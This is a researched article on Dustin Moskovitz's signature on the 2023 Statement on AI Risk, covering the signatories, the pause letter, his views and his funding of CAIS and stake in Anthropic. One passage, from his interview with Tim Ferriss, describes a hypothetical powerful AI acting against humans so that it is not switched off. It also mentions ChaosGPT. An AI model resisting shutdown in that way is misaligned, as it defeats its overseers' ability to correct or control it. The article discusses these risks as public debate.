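# Dustin Moskovitz and the 2023 Statement on AI Risk

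## What the statement says and where Moskovitz's name appears

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside ...". Hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures signed it, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who was then running the software company Asana and giving away his fortune through a foundation.

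Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, founded CAIS with Oliver Zhang in 2022 and became its director. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the organisation's mission as reducing large-scale risks from AI through research, advocacy and "field-building", which means drawing more people into work on the subject. David Krueger, a computer scientist then at the University of Cambridge, had the idea of a one-sentence text and also signed it.

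### The preamble and its two aims

CAIS printed a short preamble above the sentence, giving two aims. The first was to make the most severe risks of AI easier to discuss. CAIS wrote that experts, journalists and policymakers were already discussing many dangers of AI, but that people could still find it hard to voice concern about the worst of them. The second aim was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously.

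In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on indefinitely. A private worry is not common knowledge, even if many people share it. A researcher who fears extinction may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to find the idea absurd, while several of them keep quiet for the same reason. With a public list of names, readers can see who has signed and know that everyone else can see it too.

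Hendrycks described the problem to the New York Times in similar terms. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that Hendrycks saw the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted such fears only in private. Hendrycks said that even people in the field wrongly believed only a handful of their colleagues had these fears.

The statement was kept short for the same purpose. Hendrycks wanted signatures from people who disagreed about which dangers mattered most and what to do about them, and he told Roose that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He gave Fortune a more practical reason, that people might object to small details in a longer text (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). The statement therefore proposes no policy, but Hendrycks said he hoped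 it would prompt more thought about policies that could reduce the risks.

Hendrycks made a longer case on behalf of CAIS in the press release. He compared the moment with the years before the atomic bomb and said that AI called for the same level of effort that countries had put into preventing nuclear war. He also wanted governments and the industry to deal with nearer dangers at the same time, including misinformation and the malicious use of AI. The signatories had signed only the 22-word statement.

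### Who signed

More than 350 people had signed the statement when it was released. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had first shown it to a few prominent AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's potential harms. According to Roose, it then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. CAIS said it verified signatories by email or personal contact, a useful precaution because anyone can enter a famous name on an online petition.

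CAIS sorted the names into two categories, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", which do not cleanly separate scientists from business people. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are in the first category. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is in the second. So are the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the musician Grimes. Roose's description of the signatories as people "working in A.I." is therefore too narrow. Many were professors of physics, law or philosophy who could add their standing to the statement but had no technical knowledge of AI to offer.

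CAIS still highlighted the scientists who signed. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had helped build the GPT language models, and David Silver of Google DeepMind had helped build the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the best-known AI systems of the period. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed too.

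Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, as CAIS pointed out in its press release. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed by the day of publication. Moskovitz, who signed, had co-founded the company when it was called Facebook. The list of signatories does not show this connection, because his entry does not mention Facebook.

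### Moskovitz's entry

The Internet Archive saved a copy of the Center for AI Safety's full list of signatories at 15:07 UTC on 31 May 2023, the day after publication. Moskovitz is 67th on that copy, under Other Notable Figures, as "Co-founder & CEO, Asana". He comes last in a short run of technology founders, after Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Adam D'Angelo of Quora and Simon Last of Notion.

The copy shows that Moskovitz had signed by 31 May, so he signed either in time for the release or within about a day of it. It doesn't show which, because CAIS kept adding names after the launch. His place on the list doesn't show when he signed either, because CAIS did not order the names by signing date. Bill Gates, for example, is missing from the 31 May copy but is eighth on a later one.

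His entry has hardly changed since. In October 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* still listed him as co-founder and chief executive of Asana, but he had moved down to 96th place because CAIS had inserted newer names above his, including Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and the philosopher Peter Singer. In January 2026, a shorter version of the page showed only 50 names, the first 49 from the 2024 list in the same order, followed by Hendrycks. Moskovitz, Chalmers and Dennett were too far down the 2024 list to be included, so Moskovitz's absence does not suggest that he withdrew.

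The entry also leaves out his philanthropy, a more important omission than Facebook. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, advises the foundation on its grants and had made grants to CAIS. Three Open Philanthropy staff signed the statement with their employer listed: Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, its co-chief executive. The page doesn't link them to Moskovitz, whose fortune backed their employer.

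CAIS listed two affiliations for some signatories. D'Angelo appears as chief executive of Quora and a board member of OpenAI, and several professors appear with both a university and a company. But Tallinn's entry mentions only Skype, although he had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the same risks. Most signatories, including Moskovitz, are listed with one job, usually their best known. There is no record of whether he or CAIS chose the wording of his entry.

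### Moskovitz in May 2023

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook with his Harvard roommate Mark Zuckerberg and others, and was its first chief technology officer. He left in 2008 to found Asana, which sells project management software and listed its shares in September 2020. The introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* gives this outline and adds that he stepped down as chief executive in 2025. So "CEO" was accurate when he signed the statement in 2023.

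As chief executive of Asana, Moskovitz had a direct interest in AI. On 12 June 2023, less than two weeks after the statement came out, Moskovitz (2023), in *Asana CEO*, objected to "dystopian stories about the future of work" and argued that AI would make work more human. The byline described him as co-founder and chief executive of Asana, as did his entry on the list of signatories. His optimism about AI in the office is compatible with signing a warning about extinction, since the article concerned the tools of 2023 and the statement concerned what more advanced systems might do.

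His money came mostly from his early stake in Facebook. In March 2025, when he announced that he would leave the top job at Asana, NBC Bay Area reported that he was worth more than $16 billion and held about 53% of Asana's outstanding shares. He had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by the very rich to donate most of their wealth, in 2010. Open Philanthropy named "potential risks from advanced AI" as one of its areas of work. When Moskovitz signed the statement in 2023, he was both a software executive and a funder of the field that had produced it, but the list identified him only as an executive.

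### The pause letter of March 2023

The statement was the second public appeal of its kind in about two months. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) introduced it as "yet another warning". The earlier appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter soon known as the pause letter. It was longer and demanded that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released a week before the letter. The halt was to last at least six months and be "public and verifiable". Companies build a model's abilities during training by running huge amounts of data through it, so the halt would have delayed the next generation of systems while leaving existing ones in use.

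The Institute based part of its argument on OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important for independent reviewers to examine future systems before training began, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The Institute said that point had arrived. It also wanted more government regulation, independent audits, tracking of the largest collections of computing hardware, and public money for safety research.

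More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The total later passed 30,000. Few signatures came from the leading AI companies, whose work the pause would have interrupted.

Two months later the heads of those companies signed the CAIS sentence. Altman had complained in the spring that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The 22-word sentence has even less nuance, as Meyer observed, but it leaves out the pause, which Altman had objected to. Gates had also turned the letter down, because he thought asking one group to stop would not solve the problem, and he could sign the new sentence without changing his mind. Hinton had held back from criticising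 any company while Google employed him, and he had left by the end of May, so his absence in March is weak evidence of what he thought of the wording of either text.

Meyer suggested a less flattering reason for the company heads to sign, which was that the sentence made their technology sound powerful and asked for nothing that could restrict them later. This explanation fits the difference between the two lists. It fits less well with Altman's actions that month, when he asked the US Senate for AI regulation and backed licensing for makers of the most advanced models. It also does not explain why many people signed both texts, including Bengio, Russell, Mostaque, Leahy, Tallinn, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. They already accepted both claims, and the CAIS sentence was the weaker one.

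Supporters and opponents of a pause could therefore both sign the CAIS statement, so readers cannot infer from a signature, including Moskovitz's, whether the signer supported or opposed one.

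## What his signature endorsed and what it left open

### The claims in the sentence

When Moskovitz signed the statement, he accepted that extinction from AI is a real risk and that people can reduce it. He also accepted that reducing it should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. That makes sense only if the risk from AI is large enough to deserve money and political attention from many countries.

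That comparison doesn't imply that the risks are equally likely or equally deadly, since two problems can differ in both and still be priorities. Pandemics have killed millions of people many times, for example, while no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's press release, headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", equated the risks more closely than the signed wording does. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who also signed, read the statement more loosely, writing on his blog soon afterwards that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction".

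The statement contains no probability, date or policy, as critics soon pointed out. It also leaves open how AI might cause extinction. One signatory may fear that someone will build a weapon using AI, while another may fear that an AI system will escape human control.

People who disagree about most other questions could therefore sign the statement. Suppose an economist puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%. With about 8 billion people alive, that equals 80 million deaths on average, more than most estimates for the 1918 influenza pandemic. She could expect AI to turn out well and still think a danger of this size deserves a global effort.

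A physicist who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 50% would probably find the statement weak, and he may want an international ban on more powerful systems. But if he thinks this risk matters more than any other problem, he must also think it should be a priority, so he can sign without compromising his views.

An engineer might instead want AI development to go faster, with much more safety research alongside it. She thinks speed helps mitigate the risk because it lets careful companies stay ahead of careless ones and gives researchers the powerful models they need to study before they can learn to control them. The physicist thinks her plan would increase the danger, but both can sincerely sign the statement.

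Still, someone who regards extinction from AI as a fantasy could not honestly sign the sentence, nor could someone who thinks the danger is real but beyond human influence. The first exclusion matters because Moskovitz himself used to regard extinction from AI as a fantasy.

### Why people sign open letters

A signatory's reasons can differ from what the text says. In *Why They're Worried*, written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, and 21 of them gave interviews.

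Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory admitted not reading all of it. They signed anyway because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted to say so in public. Some hoped to prompt regulators to act. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to its rivals.

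Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that their sample was very small and biased. Only about a quarter of the people they emailed took part, and those with strong feelings about the letter may have been more likely to reply. Many came from one university.

The CAIS statement is a single sentence about extinction, whereas the pause letter contained a long series of claims and a demand, so a signatory could more easily dislike most of the letter and still support its general direction. These interviews show that experts sometimes sign a text to draw attention to a problem without accepting its literal wording. They don't show that most CAIS signatories disbelieved in the danger they had signed a warning about. Whether Moskovitz signed without accepting the literal wording has to be judged from what he has said himself.

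### What Moskovitz said in 2023

Moskovitz is not known to have publicly explained why he signed. He did not mention the statement in his essays on AI that summer or when he discussed AI safety in later interviews. He may have commented on it on social media, where he also posts about AI. His other remarks on AI are the best available guide to his view.

Two days after CAIS published the statement, Moskovitz's company, Asana (2023), announced AI tools to help users write, to summarise meetings and comment threads, and to answer questions about projects, with new features running on OpenAI's language models. "Asana is an AI-first product now", Moskovitz said in the announcement. That week he was on a public list of people worried about extinction from AI while his company was selling products built on the models of OpenAI, whose chief executive had also signed.

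Asana also published five principles for its use of AI, including keeping people accountable for decisions and being open about how the company handled data. In the fourth, Asana committed to safety "in the short and long run" and promised to "balance speed with responsibility". Its long-run aim was to keep AI "aligned with human values and objectives in Asana". In AI research, alignment means making AI systems pursue what people want, but the words "in Asana" limit the promise to the company's own product. The principles also appeared in a press release for customers and investors, which is weak evidence of what Asana's chief executive believed about extinction.

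Moskovitz wrote a little more personally in his Fortune essay of 12 June, saying that his worries about AI "go well beyond the potential impact to work" and that he believed "we'll overcome them". He did not name the worries. In a longer version that July, *AI can make work more human*, Moskovitz (2023) predicted a future that would be "unimaginably good" but said people would have to "actively steer" away from grim possibilities. As remedies for bad workplaces, he suggested a stronger social safety net, so that workers could leave miserable jobs, and company boards that looked beyond shareholders' interests. He did not suggest any remedy for the risk of extinction.

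Moskovitz gave a much fuller account that summer to the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Dustin Moskovitz, Co-Founder of Asana and Facebook*. He called the risks "very serious", though less likely to occur than Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks. He gave no figure, and Yudkowsky is a researcher known for his extreme pessimism about advanced AI, so Moskovitz's estimate could be anything from a small chance to a very large one. He said he woke up every day amazed at what AI could do, "And also I hope it doesn't kill us." He compared AI safety to wearing a seatbelt, which a driver puts on despite expecting to arrive, while relying on traffic rules and licences to protect everyone else.

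Moskovitz was already grouping AI with pandemics in his philanthropy, and he told Ferriss that he and his colleagues called this category "global catastrophic risks". He defined these as events that would cause extinction or set modern civilisation back 2,000 years, so the category is wider than the extinction risk named in the statement. Some people who work on such risks give great weight to the trillions of people who might live in the future. Moskovitz preferred not to take that reasoning far, because he thought the threats were close enough to affect people alive now.

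He also described how AI could cause a catastrophe, which the statement does not do. He began with biological weapons, where he saw more agreement. He said the language models of 2023 could give only a little help to someone who wanted to engineer a pathogen, but models one to three generations later might help that person past each obstacle. People often asked him what the equivalent of uranium was, meaning a material that governments could control. He told Ferriss that biology had none and that attackers might be able to use ordinary equipment, so he thought biological weapons would be harder to control than nuclear ones in this respect.

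He also described the danger of a failure of alignment. People do not agree on what fairness requires, so they cannot easily specify it for a machine. If developers build a system to pursue some goal as fully as possible, it will do better with more resources and more control, and it will fail if someone switches it off. Whatever its goal, a powerful enough system might therefore act against humans, since they are the most likely to switch it off. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Moskovitz added that the argument does not require the system to be conscious.

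His main concern, however, was competition. He told Ferriss he felt "pretty good" about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders he knew and believed to care about safety. But he counted at least ten other developers, and safety work takes time and money, so a careful company risks falling behind a careless one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users and cut them off, but once it releases an open model for download, users can easily strip out the protections.

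The same worry about time led Moskovitz to disagree with the physicist David Deutsch, whose book *The Beginning of Infinity* he admired. Both believed people could solve the problems of AI. Deutsch wanted no constraints on it, but Moskovitz doubted there would be time to solve them, because extremely powerful systems might arrive in ten years or even the next year. When he discussed these dangers with Ferriss, he called for a "concerted effort" on safety but did not ask developers to slow down.

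These remarks make it unlikely that he signed the statement only to draw attention to AI in general. He thought AI might kill enormous numbers of people, he could explain how, and he had reasons to think the work was urgent.

### From science fiction to short timelines

Moskovitz had earlier dismissed concerns about AI. In the October 2025 interview with Stratechery, he said he had been investing in AI since 2012, when he backed a company called Vicarious. Around that time he also started donating in circles close to the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them worried about AI, but he recalled thinking, "That's sci-fi". He assumed that developers would keep a dangerous system cut off from the internet and shut it down if anything went wrong.

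He now calls that belief "so dumb". He said that developers connected their systems to the internet straight away, and that the most impressive demonstrations had the fewest controls. He had also assumed that nobody would give an AI a destructive goal, until someone built ChaosGPT, a program instructed to destroy the world.

He had underrated the technology too. Around the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, he thought such systems could not do mathematics and would never scale. He later reviewed such predictions and found them "totally wrong". By October 2025 he was "pretty much a short timelines person", meaning that he thought extremely powerful AI might be close. He qualified this later in the Stratechery interview, saying that his timelines were "inclusive of short timelines" and that he did not know what would happen. He wanted to prepare for the possibility that timelines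 were short.

He did not date the change precisely, but his conversation with Ferriss shows that most of it had happened by the summer of 2023. By then he was taking seriously the possibility of extremely powerful AI within a year. The statement came after his change of mind, and there is no sign that it caused the change. He still had extinction in mind in 2025, when he said that, "if we survive", he expected several developers to share power rather than one to win the race.

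### "I'm not on that letter"

In the same conversation with Stratechery, Moskovitz objected to outsiders treating effective altruists as a single bloc. He said those who want a pause in AI development are "just a particular subgroup" and added, "I'm not on that letter". He did not name the letter, so a reader who knows only that he signed a famous warning about AI could think he was denying that he had signed it.

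He almost certainly meant the pause letter of March 2023. He was talking about people who want a pause, and that letter asked for one. He signed the CAIS statement, which did not ask for a pause. The other candidate is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. According to the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, its signatories called for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. That is a longer and more conditional halt than people usually mean by a pause. Moskovitz also recorded the interview on 10 October, before the Institute published that statement.

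His remark put some distance between him and campaigners for a pause, but he still favored slowing down. He told Stratechery that the better way to go fast was "to go slow, or at least slower than we are". He expected "something pretty bad" to happen with AI, and thought the reaction would hurt both Asana and the AI companies. His argument for caution was partly commercial, and he made it as chairman of a company that sells AI products.

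### The call to slow down in 2026

Thirteen months later, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, Moskovitz made the point more bluntly in a statement to The New York Times. He had been an early investor in the company. Jacobine (2026) reproduced much of the article in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz said that he and his wife had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that AI development was going too quickly. He wanted Anthropic and all the other leading developers to "slow down and stop racing".

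In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Moskovitz was asking for something that the leaders of the main companies had already endorsed in public. But he was also telling them to "stop racing", which suggests he did not think they had stopped.

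His 2026 position goes beyond the sentence he signed in 2023. The engineer who wants faster development could sign the CAIS statement, but she would have to reject what he told the Times. His new position is closer to his own arguments from 2023, when he already worried that competition would put careful companies at a disadvantage and that safety work would run out of time. In 2026 he added a remedy and included Anthropic among the companies that needed it, although in 2023 he had said he felt good about how it was behaving.

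Moskovitz did not adopt the demands of the pause letter, which specified a minimum length for the pause and the systems it would cover. He did not say how much the companies should slow down, or whether one should slow down if its rivals refused.

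## How his grants and investments bear on the signature

When Moskovitz signed the statement, his foundation had just become the largest known funder of CAIS, the organisation behind it. He also owned a stake in Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too. We can't infer from either fact why Moskovitz signed, but both affect how much weight his signature deserves.

### How the money moves

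Moskovitz and Tuna give through Good Ventures, which has no staff. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, they work closely with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which they co-founded. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate organisations and recommend grants, which Good Ventures funds.

The couple have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation. Coefficient Giving's total is higher, at $7 billion, because it also advises other donors, but most of that came from the couple's fortune, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put spending on building the field of AI safety at more than $580 million.

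Moskovitz has a say in how Open Philanthropy works, though he doesn't seem to run it. The *Coefficient Giving* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Tuna as chair and Moskovitz as one of five board members, alongside Karnofsky. Moskovitz told Stratechery that he sometimes disagreed with the program officers, the staff who choose grants in each field. But while he was running Asana, he lacked the time "to really pursue my version of the argument", which was one reason he gave up the job in 2025. This suggests that the staff usually decided in 2023. There is no public record of whether he discussed or approved the grants to CAIS.

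### The grants to CAIS

Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to CAIS within a year.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant, for about one year of operations |

The three grants awarded before the statement total $10,618,729, and all four total $12,485,288. None of the published descriptions mentions the statement. The February grant had the narrowest purpose. According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, it paid for a workshop on how well AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them, prizes at a machine-learning conference, and philosophers to study AI safety.

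General support is different because a charity can spend it on whatever it likes. CAIS could have used some of it to pay the people who collected the signatures. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* describes CAIS as doing technical research and field-building. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* adds "advocacy". Open Philanthropy therefore seems to have known by the spring of 2023 that it was paying for some public campaigning, unless it wrote the 2023 description after the statement came out. There is no evidence that it asked for the statement or saw it in advance.

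CAIS had an earlier large donor in FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran until it went bankrupt in November 2022. Nover's *Hard Numbers* reports that FTX gave CAIS $6.5 million that year, and PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) dates the payments from May to September. Intellispect, which republishes data from charities' tax returns, lists CAIS's 2022 contributions as $6,658,500, so nearly all of them appear to have come from FTX. The remainder is smaller than Good Ventures' first grant, so CAIS probably received that grant in 2023.

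CAIS spent $816,760 in 2022 and had $5.9 million in cash at the end of the year. A web page with one sentence and a list of names is cheap to produce, so CAIS could probably have published the statement without any money from Good Ventures. But CAIS had also received money from FTX, and by October 2023 FTX's new managers were demanding information about the payments in court and considering whether they could get the money back. The three grants from Good Ventures were worth 13 times what CAIS had spent in 2022, so CAIS could keep operating without the FTX money.

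Good Ventures was by far the largest recorded donor to CAIS in 2023, the year of the statement. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists $9,185,729 from Good Ventures that year, about 86% of the total listed. That sum equals the November and April grants combined. The compilation omits the February and October grants, $909,000 from the charity Founders Pledge that appears in Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, and gifts from individuals. Good Ventures' share of CAIS's total income was therefore probably below 86%, though still large.

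In October 2023, less than five months after the statement, Open Philanthropy decided to stop funding the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* gives the length of the remaining support but no reason for ending it, and neither Open Philanthropy nor CAIS appears to have published one. Grantmakers may end support because they expect a charity to find other donors or because their own priorities have changed, so the timing alone does not show that the statement displeased Open Philanthropy.

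Open Philanthropy's public records show no later grant to CAIS. Moskovitz has since also started giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises donors, including Jaan Tallinn, on grants. In its 2026 round, the Fund listed Moskovitz and Tallinn as joint funders of dozens of organisations, but it listed Tallinn alone as the funder of CAIS's grant. It also listed Tallinn alone for many other groups, so this is weak evidence that Moskovitz had turned against CAIS.

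One of the joint grants went to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Moskovitz's share was $480,000, if the Fund lists the amounts in the same order as the donors. The year before, he had distanced himself from campaigners for a pause. He may have changed his mind, or he may be willing to fund campaigners whose demands he doesn't fully share. If the second is true, his foundation's support for CAIS is also poor evidence that he agreed with everything CAIS said.

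### The gift to OpenAI

Moskovitz's philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, as the press has often reported and the grant records confirm. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $10 million a year for three years, and Good Ventures lists the same terms. OpenAI was then a non-profit and the money was a gift, so Moskovitz received no shares.

Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky took it and agreed to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance with one other member. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader partnership, which it expected to do more good than the money. It reasoned that if AI that could transform the world arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to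 encourage research on alignment.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, according to Fortune (2025). The New York Times reported, in the article that Jacobine reproduced, that Moskovitz eventually fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. The article does not date the falling-out. In the summer of 2023 he told Ferriss that he felt "pretty good" about OpenAI, so the falling-out either came later or had not shaken his confidence in its approach to safety.

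### The stake in Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, and named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant.

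Moskovitz also became an observer on Anthropic's board, which let him attend its meetings without a vote. He described himself as an observer in October 2025, and the Times referred to the role in the past tense in November 2026. It's unclear when he took up the role, or whether he held it when he signed the statement.

In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the Times they did this so they would not personally profit from selling the stock on the public market. He declined to name the non-profit.

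The stake would now be worth billions of dollars, according to the Times, but its exact size is not public. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by late November. At $1 trillion, 0.1% of the company is worth $1 billion, about 80 times what Good Ventures gave CAIS.

### Whether he meant it

Moskovitz's grants and investments are evidence about whether he believed the sentence he signed and whether his name adds independent support for it. They have no bearing on whether the sentence is true, since people can sincerely believe something false, and a shareholder with a great deal to gain can be right. Whether AI could cause human extinction depends on what AI systems turn out to be capable of and how well people control them.

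The usual argument for his sincerity is that his money was supporting work on AI risk long before he signed, and people rarely spend large sums on a danger they consider imaginary, so he probably believed in this one. The dates support the first part of this argument, since the OpenAI grant and another to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, both came more than five years before the statement. Open Philanthropy recommended $3,750,000 for the institute in October 2017, as recorded in its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

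The second step is doubtful because, by his own account, he dismissed the danger as science fiction when he began donating in these circles and was still underrating language models around 2019, two years after the $30 million grant to OpenAI. The early grants are better evidence of what Open Philanthropy's staff believed than of what he believed.

A funder can also pay for protection against something it considers unlikely. Open Philanthropy described the OpenAI grant this way, writing that it would "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". But someone who thinks extinction from AI is unlikely can still sign the statement honestly, so this is only a limited objection to his sincerity.

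The grants are therefore consistent with Moskovitz having signed sincerely, but they don't prove it. His comments to Ferriss in the summer of 2023 are better evidence, because he explained in his own words how AI might kill people. He later gave up running Asana, partly to spend more time on AI safety. That also suggests he was sincere, because time is harder for a billionaire to replace than money.

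### How much his name adds

A list of signatures is persuasive partly because the signers seem to have reached the same conclusion independently. If 350 people relied on one adviser, their agreement would be little more informative than the adviser's opinion. Moskovitz's foundation had awarded CAIS $10.6 million in the seven months before the statement. On this argument, when he endorsed CAIS's sentence he was partly endorsing his own project, and a reader should not count him as an outside expert whom CAIS had won over.

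The best reply is that Moskovitz gave money to CAIS and CAIS paid him nothing. Being paid makes a witness less credible, but Moskovitz could have refused to sign without losing any income. If anyone was under pressure, it was CAIS, which had a reason to write something its largest donor would like.

This reply shows that nobody bought his signature, but it doesn't make his judgement independent. He had formed his views among the people who built the field. In 2017 Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. By 2023 Karnofsky and Dario Amodei had both signed the statement, and Moskovitz had funded Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led, and invested in Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic. Their three signatures are less independent evidence than those of three strangers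 would be.

The effect on the whole list is smaller. Without Moskovitz and the three Open Philanthropy employees who signed, it would still have hundreds of names, including Hinton and Bengio, who built their reputations through decades of research. Some of the other signatories probably worked for groups that Open Philanthropy funded, since it had funded the field for years, but counting them would require checking every name against the grant records. Moskovitz's signature was also not strong technical evidence, because he is not an AI researcher. It mainly showed that a prominent technology executive was willing to take the risk seriously in public, which was one of the things CAIS wanted the list to show.

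### What he stood to gain

Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic when he signed and did not transfer the shares until early 2025. The signature served his financial interests only if the statement made regulation more likely and regulation would help Anthropic more than hurt it. Even if both were true, that would not show that he signed for profit.

The first assumption is plausible, since Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would prompt thinking about policy, but one name among more than 350 can have contributed very little. It is harder to say whether regulation would help Anthropic. Safety rules can protect established companies by raising costs for new ones, but they can also delay the products of the companies they cover. In 2023 Anthropic was a young company competing with Google, which could afford lawyers and compliance staff far more easily.

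The evidence mostly suggests that he was not motivated by profit. His foundation was funding work on AI risk in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed. He later gave up the personal gain from his Anthropic shares, well before the company went public. On the day it went public, he called on Anthropic and its rivals to slow down, which an investor who wanted the share price to rise would be unlikely to do.

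Still, the transfer came almost two years after the signature, so it can't prove what he was thinking in May 2023. Because the non-profit is unnamed, outsiders also cannot check how much influence he has over it or what it will do with the money. Semafor reported that Coefficient Giving was likely to become one of the two main channels for donations from people made rich by AI companies' share sales. Coefficient Giving, which he helps to govern, could therefore gain from Anthropic's success even though he will not.

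Moskovitz worries about a different conflict. He told Stratechery that funding AI developers may speed up the development of dangerous abilities even when the donor's goal is safety, and that direct safety research carries the same risk. He called the tension "super real" and said he did not feel he had resolved it.

A conflict of interest exists whether or not it changes what someone does. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, even if she would have ruled the same way without them. Moskovitz had a conflict of this kind on 30 May 2023. There is little evidence that it influenced him, but readers of the list had no chance to consider the conflict.

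### Whether the list should have disclosed it

CAIS had some reasons to keep the entries short. It was listing hundreds of people, and including all their donations and shares would have made the names hard to find. Open Philanthropy had also published its grants to CAIS, so readers could look them up. And the statement was an expression of opinion, which people don't generally expect to include the disclosures that scientific journals require.

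These reasons justify leaving out most people's finances, but not the fact that a signatory was the organiser's largest donor. Readers could see from Altman's entry that he ran an AI company and would probably gain or lose from regulation. Moskovitz's entry, "Co-founder & CEO, Asana", did not indicate that he had funded CAIS or owned part of Anthropic, so readers would not have known to look for a connection unless they already suspected one.

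Tallinn's entry had a similar gap. It named only Skype, although he had led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. His known support for CAIS at the time was much smaller than Moskovitz's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) recommended $22,000 for CAIS, in a round financed by Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. The three grants from Moskovitz's foundation were worth more than 480 times that amount. According to Austin's *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (2023), the Fund had announced the round by 30 April 2023, a month before the statement.

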